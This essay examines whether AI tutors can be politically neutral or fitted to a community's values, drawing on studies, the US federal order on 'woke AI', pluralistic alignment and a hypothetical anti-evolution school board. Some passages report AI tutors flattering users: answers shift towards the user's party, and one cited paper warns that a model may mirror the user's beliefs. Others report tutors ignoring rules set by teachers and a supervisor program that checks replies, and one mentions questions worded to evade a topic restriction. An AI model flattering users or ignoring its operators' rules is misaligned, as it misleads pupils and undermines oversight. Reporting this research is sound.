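ChatGPT's real users seem to get more cautious answers. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. AI judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised. The results are preliminary and the shift is tiny, but it runs against Wehling's suggestion that teachers bring out unfamiliar views. Vendors sell tutors partly on how well they adapt to each child, so a school that wants balance should check what its tutor remembers.

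Poor source material can also make answers less fair. *Polistemics* (2026) scored how well three models reported the positions of German and Dutch parties. With good information, every German party's score was between 94% and 99%. When the information was missing, vague or contradictory, the gaps between parties grew. In the worst case, Qwen, a Chinese model, scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. These gaps came mostly from misplaced confidence and unfaithful summaries, and partisanship contributed little. A tutor that can search the parties' own programmes should therefore be fairer than one that relies on its training.

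Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, found that ten models were worse at predicting the wording of texts from far-right and nationalist parties than from social-democratic parties. The later stage of training hardly changed this, so a vendor's instructions probably would not either. The result does not show that the models disagree with far-right and nationalist parties, but a tutor built on such a model may present those parties' case less well.

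### The federal order on neutral AI

The United States government already has a neutrality rule for the AI it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and open acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt or its test results.

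OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and give staff a way to report answers that break them. They may also ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

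The order does not cover state governments, school districts or the chatbots that pupils use at home, and it attaches no conditions to federal grants for schools. The main exception would be schools that the federal government runs, such as those for military families, if they bought an AI tutor. Florida itself set the requirement that its school AI tools be "viewpoint neutral".

The order may still influence other schools indirectly, because developers sell the same models to the government and to tutoring vendors. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness work as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic says it has trained Claude in even-handedness since early 2024, before the order, so the campaign cannot be the only reason for the work.

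### Can a tutor be neutral?

A common objection is that deciding which questions are contested is itself a value judgement. Philosophers of education have proposed several tests. Robert Dearden thought a question was controversial if people could hold opposing views without being unreasonable. Others ask whether the public in fact disagrees. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy ask whether people are still fighting over the question in legislatures, courts and elections. The cause of climate change is closed on Dearden's test but open on the test of public disagreement. Same-sex marriage is harder to classify, because American courts settled its legality in 2015, but a devout Catholic and a gay couple may both think their own view is the reasonable one.

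Nobody can remove that judgement, but people can agree on particular cases without agreeing on a philosophical test. Most Americans would treat tax rates as an open question and the wrongness of slavery as a settled one, whatever their reasons. The Beutelsbach experts did much the same when they agreed on a minimum and set their theories aside. The remaining disputes can go to a board or a committee. But pupils will ask an AI tutor questions that nobody has classified, and the model will sort them according to its developer's training.

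Whether a tutor seems balanced also depends on the observer's politics. The Swedish researchers found most models near the middle of Swedish politics, a position that would look left-wing in much of Texas. Paired prompts cover only two sides, and American tests usually take them from the two main parties. A tester can choose a range of views that suits the country and publish that choice, but a family whose views fall outside the range will still find the tutor biased.

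Some critics on the right see tests for bias as a source of bias. Ryan (2026), in *DEI's New Frontier*, objects to a model school policy from the National Education Association that calls for regularly auditing AI tools for unfairness based on race, gender, religion, political affiliation and other characteristics. Ryan argues that the union wants politically correct answers instead of accurate ones. The worry is reasonable if an audit leads a vendor to change a true answer because one group dislikes it.

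But an audit can also reveal things conservatives would object to, such as the race-based essay advice that Tan, Phalen and Demszky found. A parent who thinks schools should ignore race would want to know about it.

Critics on the left see censorship in neutrality rules. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist Trump's order as unconstitutional pressure on speech. The order gives critics grounds for suspicion, because it describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it covers, but gives no examples of right-wing ideology. A cautious vendor could keep its tutor from discussing the history of housing discrimination.

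The order does allow judgements that the user asks for, so a pupil who asked what systemic racism means should still get an explanation. The budget office's guidance also dropped the order's phrase "such as DEI" when it restated the neutrality principle. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the word "woke" appears in the guidance only in the order's title. The left would find a school neutrality rule easier to trust if its examples came from both sides.

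The audits that Ryan distrusts and the paired prompts that the budget office suggests work nearly the same way. The tester changes one detail, such as the pupil's race or the political side of the request, and compares the answers. A district could therefore run both on the same tutor.

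## Can an AI tutor be fitted to a community's values, and should it be?

A district can fit an AI tutor to its community only roughly, and the methods it can afford are the least reliable. It is reasonable to adapt the tutor's language, its examples and how it handles questions on which people honestly disagree. It is much harder to defend an adaptation that keeps pupils from learning something well established, such as evolution.

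### Writing instructions

The easiest way to fit a tutor to a community's values is to write a system prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Some tutoring systems give teachers a form for this. The one in *ELEVATE* (2026) lets them set the tutor's aim, tone, source documents and limits on sensitive topics. Writing the instructions may take an afternoon, but testing them properly takes much longer.

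Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, gave 27 American middle school teachers about an hour each to set up and test a chatbot. Twenty-four of the chatbots answered questions adequately, but only 19 followed the teacher's rules well enough to pass, and only 16 served the purpose the teacher had written down. One teacher told two models not to give the answer, and one of them gave it anyway. The teachers were beginners, and a vendor's engineers would probably do better. But experienced users seem wary. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined 94 prompts that teachers wrote for their classes, and many repeated a rule against direct answers that the teachers knew the platform already had.

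Instructions fail partly because developers train models to be helpful, while a tutor often has to hold back. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told five open models to stick to one subject, such as medicine, and refuse everything else. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused only 18% of off-topic questions, and 1% of those worded to get around the rule. Commercial tutors usually run on larger and newer models, so these figures are pessimistic for them.

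Dong and colleagues also tried strengthening the instructions. At each word, their software compares the model's predictions under the special instructions with those under ordinary ones, then exaggerates the difference. Llama's refusal rate for off-topic questions rose to 61%, but its acceptance rate for legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73%. A history tutor with that setting would decline many ordinary history questions. The technique also requires the model's word probabilities, and a vendor that rents its model usually doesn't have full access to them.

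A vendor can instead check each reply. In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, Pisan (2026) found that a tutor does not reliably withhold the answer when a frustrated student presses for it. Pisan added a supervisor program that rejects replies that reveal too much, and after several rounds of fixes the tutor met all four of its targets with simulated students. The supervisor adds some cost and delay to every reply. Checking whether a reply contains the answer to an exercise is also easier than checking whether it respects a community's view of marriage.

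How much instructions change a model's values depends on the value, the model and the language. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that prompts hardly changed how strongly models endorsed conformity and several moral positions, but could strengthen or weaken their endorsement of many other values. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B was easy to steer in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 was hard to steer in some languages but not others. A district with many immigrant families would therefore have to test its instructions in every language its pupils use.

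Changing vendors may not help much either. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a survey about human nature, truth and society. The models agreed on about half of the positions, and all of them described the social and political order as unjust. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant made it more favourable to hierarchical authority, so even a harmless-looking role can change the values a model expresses. Like Autenrieth's test, the survey forced a choice among fixed answers, so it may be a poor guide to how the same models would teach.

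### Restricting the tutor to approved texts

A district can also give the tutor a set of approved books to search before it replies. The software is not expensive, but the district needs digital copies, the publishers' permission and somebody to keep the collection up to date.

Models add a lot of their own material even when told to answer from a textbook. In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) asked six models 90 common programming questions and told them to answer from a textbook, with a page reference for every statement. The median share of clauses in an answer that closely matched something in the book was between 22% and 40%, depending on the model. The models were older, and the count probably missed some fair paraphrases, but the cause would also apply to newer models. A good explanation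 needs definitions, background and examples, and the software had searched only for passages about the question itself, so the models filled in the rest from their training.

A stricter instruction to follow the book can also make a model more likely to repeat the book's errors. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, using only questions that a model had answered correctly without the passage. When they told seven leading models to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken, the models adopted the wrong answer in 20% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% to 13% when the models could rely on their own knowledge.

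If a district requires its tutor to follow an approved textbook closely, the tutor will repeat more of the book's mistakes to pupils. It still won't always follow the book, because in most cases the models did not adopt the altered answer. A pupil who notices the mismatch may get little help resolving it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how models respond to false statements that a user attributes to a textbook or a teacher, and concludes that they push back ambiguously and ineffectively.

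### Further training on local examples

A vendor could train an open model on answers that local teachers write. This changes the model itself, so the effect does not depend on an instruction in each conversation. The teachers' time would probably cost more than the computing. Writing 2,000 answers at fifteen minutes each would take 500 hours, or about $25,000 at $50 an hour, before any testing. The vendor would have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a new model. Estonia could persuade OpenAI to help adapt ChatGPT for its schools, but a district with 2,000 pupils has no such influence.

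Nobody seems to have published a test of a school tutor trained on one community's values. Research on other models gives reason for caution, because further training can change things that nobody meant to change. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after Meta turned it into an assistant, and found that the finished version described the world as less good, less safe and less alive. They also cite research in which narrow training on bad examples changed a model's behaviour far beyond those examples. A tutor trained to doubt evolution might also become less reliable on vaccines or geology, though that is a guess.

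The other problem is who writes the examples. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that training cannot recover an opinion nobody collected. If the teachers who volunteer all attend the same few churches, or all live near the university, the tutor will reflect their values and not the district's.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a design called Modular Pluralism, in which small models, each trained on one community's texts, connect to a large general model. Developers can add a community without retraining the large model. A Catholic school association or a tribal government could build one module for many schools and spread the cost among them. But a small model trained on a community's published writing would probably reflect the views of its leaders more than those of its other members.

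### Principles chosen by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, tried letting the public write the principles that guide a model's training. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes on 275 usable statements.

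The researchers chose statements that had support in both of two groups, rather than those with the most support overall. Software sorted participants into the groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller has 83% support overall. Its score is only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. Low support in one group could therefore exclude a popular statement, which makes the rule a softer version of the English committees' veto.

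The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test. It leaned no further left or right than the other model, but its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less, apparently because it declined more political questions. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. A school would probably prefer the explanation.

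The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) said still needed investigating. They left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflicted, which is how most school disputes begin. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplied scores answer part of that objection, but they protect only groups that the software detects, and it would count a religious minority making up 3% of the participants as part of one of the two large groups.

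Public consultation has continued on a small scale. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge how its models should behave, and changed some of its written rules in response. A district could copy the voting stage for little money, since the software is free, and put the winning statements into a system prompt. The tutor's behavior would then depend on how well the model follows prompts. The statement "be unbiased and objective" would win easily, but it gives no guidance on what the tutor should say about Robert E. Lee.

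### Three ways to reflect disagreement

Voting is a way to find principles that most people share, but a community also has lasting disagreements. Research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect differing human values instead of a single set, distinguishes three ways to handle these disagreements. The question of whether the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was justified illustrates how they differ.

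| Approach | What the tutor does | What a tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism, named after the range of publicly acceptable views | Sets out the main reasonable positions | Whether any view that people seriously hold is missing, and whether the tutor invented any |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a chosen outlook, such as Catholic teaching on killing civilians | Whether the answer matches what people with that outlook believe |
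| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as Americans do: 35% justified, 31% not justified, the rest unsure | Whether the proportions match the survey |

Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results but poorly suited to tutoring. One pupil would be told that the bombing was justified and a classmate that it was not, purely by chance. A model can also match the overall figures while being wrong about the groups within a population. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swaps the two groups still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

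Steerable pluralism suits a school whose families chose its outlook, such as a Catholic or Quaker school, but the tutor may caricature that outlook. A model told to answer as a Catholic will certainly change its answers. Wu and Bodhwani stress that this change is not evidence of accuracy, which a tester can establish only by comparing the answers with what Catholics actually think. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adds that models can reach similarly accurate decisions while following an organisation's reasoning to very different degrees. A tutor could therefore pass a test on familiar questions and go wrong on new ones.

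A public school with mixed families mostly needs Overton pluralism, which resembles the Beutelsbach rule. The evidence for it is thin. Only four of the studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's strictest criteria tested it, and all four used a general population rather than a particular country or subgroup. A model that offers a fair range of views overall may still not offer it to each pupil. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model may mirror back whatever the user already believes. A tutor that did this would make each child more certain without leaving them better informed, though the paper tested only two models.

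### What teachers in Hawaiʻi wanted

None of these methods lets a community see how a tutor treats its culture. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked 22 public school educators on Oʻahu what kind of tool would help. Hawaiʻi's schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and some teach entirely in Hawaiian. In March 2025 the researchers held four one-hour workshops at two elementary schools, one with a Hawaiian-language programme. Participants discussed AI answers the researchers had collected, then sketched tools for catching problems.

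In one example, ChatGPT or Gemini wrote fifth-graders in Honolulu a mathematics puzzle about picking pineapples. Several teachers found it offensive because of the role of pineapple plantations in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, and suggested *kalo* (taro) instead. In another, a simulated Captain Cook described his voyages as feats of navigation.

The teachers' five main concerns about culture were that AI tools got facts wrong, gave a tourist's view of Hawaiʻi, presented its history from the American government's side, left out the islands' ethnic mix and showed Hawaiian culture as something from the past. In one factual error, ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Maui. Half of the teachers had already come across biased answers in their own work. The workshops cannot show how common these problems are, because they involved few people and no parents or pupils, and the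 researchers had chosen examples likely to provoke criticism.

The teachers imagined three tools. The first would trace a source's author and that author's teachers, because versions of a traditional story differ and trust depends on who passed it on. The second would show which perspectives an answer included and which it left out. The third would let teachers and pupils flag problems, partly to teach pupils to spot bias themselves. Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas in a design for a browser tool with a shared, locally hosted database of reports.

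The teachers did not agree on who should run it. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. Some teachers saw nothing wrong with the pineapples, and some had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that an AI image had misrepresented. A district that picked a few teachers at random to check its tutor could easily miss what a Native Hawaiian teacher would notice at once. This supports the recommendation in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) that public bodies require evidence of community involvement before they buy systems that deal with contested social concepts.

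### The case against following the local majority

Replacing pineapples with taro makes a tutor more accurate as well as more local, but some local preferences would make it less accurate or less fair. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should not follow a population's preferences when they conflict with a fixed minimum they call the floor. They say an AI system should be competent, and should pursue that goal only in ways that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, they welcome adaptation, both in things like language and manners and in real trade-offs, such as how much weight to give family duty against personal ambition.

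Kazeev and Phan chose their examples to be uncomfortable. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people say that getting a job through personal connections is common, and an AI that helped people do so would strengthen a practice that many of them resent. Large minorities in rich democracies reject evolution or the safety of vaccines. Kazeev and Phan conclude that a system faithful to everyone's majority views would still be biased and would only offer a choice of biases.

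The best reply is that few supporters of pluralism want to copy majorities. Overton pluralism covers only reasonable views, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises training on average preferences because it erases legitimate differences, including those of minorities. Kazeev and Phan accept that leading pluralists already set limits, so the dispute is mostly about who sets them. Voters can remove a school board that sets bad limits, but they cannot remove a developer. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair vote can still produce a bad rule, and that developers should publish their limits and let people challenge them.

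The four minimum requirements constrain a tutor's factual claims more than its moral advice. Parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 countries and territories. An accurate tutor would have to report the evidence that this does harm, but it could still recommend a light smack without breaking any of the requirements. Deciding what a majority may do to children requires a theory of who has authority over children's education.

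### Parents, majorities, minorities and children

The political philosopher Amy Gutmann argued in *Democratic Education* (1987) that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over schools, because none of them can be trusted with all of it. She would therefore let elected bodies make most decisions, including unwise ones, within two limits. The first, nonrepression, forbids anyone to use education to stop children from thinking rationally about competing ideas of a good life and a good society. The second, nondiscrimination, requires that every child who can learn receive an education good enough to let them take part in democratic politics.

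These limits protect minorities from the majority, and children from both the majority and their own parents. They would let a board choose a tutor that withholds answers or one that explains right away, but not one that gives immigrants' children less thorough explanations or hides the arguments for a rival political party.

William Galston, another political philosopher, gives parents more freedom. In "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995) and *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he argued that a free society should protect diverse ways of life and should not push everyone towards critical self-examination. In his view, people are free to live by inherited faith, and parents should normally be able to raise their children in it. The state may still insist that children develop normally, learn enough to function in society and remain able to leave their community as adults, which includes knowing that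 other ways of life exist.

Gutmann and Galston would disagree about a tutor that asks a religious child, "Why do you believe that?" Gutmann sees learning to answer such questions as part of becoming a citizen. Galston's argument supports a family that does not want a machine asking a nine-year-old such questions every evening. If the choice were that simple, I would side with Galston on the tutor and with Gutmann on the classroom, because a teacher can see when a question upsets a child.

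Neither philosopher gives one family authority over another's child. Galston's argument supports excusing a pupil, but not rewriting the tutor for the whole district. The child has a separate claim, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the right to an open future. Under this right, adults should not close off choices the child will be entitled to make later.

### A district that objects to evolution

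A rural school board, backed by most local parents, might ask for a biology tutor that avoids evolution or tells pupils it is false. American courts have already decided much of this for public schools. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down Arkansas's ban on teaching evolution, and in 1987 it struck down a Louisiana law that required schools teaching evolution to teach "creation science" too. In 2005 a federal judge stopped the board in Dover, Pennsylvania, from promoting intelligent design, and the district paid about $1 million in legal fees. A public school board whose tutor rejected evolution would almost certainly lose in court, and one whose tutor avoided it for religious reasons would be at serious risk of losing. A private school could legally use either kind of tutor.

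Neither version would be easy to build well. Pupils will ask why antibiotics stop working or why whales have hip bones, and a tutor that leaves out evolution cannot answer properly. Removing evolution from the approved texts would not be enough to keep it out of lessons, since models also draw on their training. India's national textbook council cut evolution from its tenth-grade science book in 2023, but a tutor based on that book might still explain it to a pupil who asked.

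A tutor would need deliberate instructions to deny evolution. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that three open models did not drift towards false balance when users voiced doubts about evolution, vaccines or climate change. But instructions from the system's owner can affect a model much more than a user's doubts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots told to argue for a conspiracy theory can convince people to believe it.

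The board's best argument is practical. If the tutor teaches evolution, some families will refuse it for every subject, and a few will leave the public schools, as some did in Kanawha County. Their children might learn less biology than from a tutor that left evolution out. The board can also argue that local taxpayers should not have to fund lessons that most of them think false.

That argument does not support a tutor that denies evolution. Denial would fail Kazeev and Phan's test of accuracy, and it would mislead every child, including those whose parents accept evolution. Whether a tutor may leave evolution out is harder to judge. Kazeev and Phan say a developer may obey a law that requires it to omit something, if it discloses the omission, but not a law that requires it to state a falsehood. Under Gutmann's stricter principle, a board that left evolution out to stop pupils from weighing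 the idea would be repressing it. Even on Galston's view, a child needs to know that the idea exists.

The board could still keep the tutor from discussing evolution if the school itself taught it. The tutor would tell pupils that their teacher covers the subject, and the district would tell parents about the rule, so neither would be misled about the omission. This depends on the teacher actually covering evolution. In a 2007 national survey of American biology teachers, the political scientists Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer found that about 13% openly promoted creationism and about 60% avoided taking a clear position. If the teacher avoids the subject too, pupils sent to the teacher will not learn about it there either.

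A better tutor would explain the evidence for evolution plainly and leave religion to families. If a pupil wrote that God made people, the tutor could say that many believers accept evolution and others do not, and suggest that she discuss the question at home. It should not tell her that her faith is wrong, even in a district where most parents would like it to. Her parents could ask the school to excuse her from the unit, and the other pupils would still study it.
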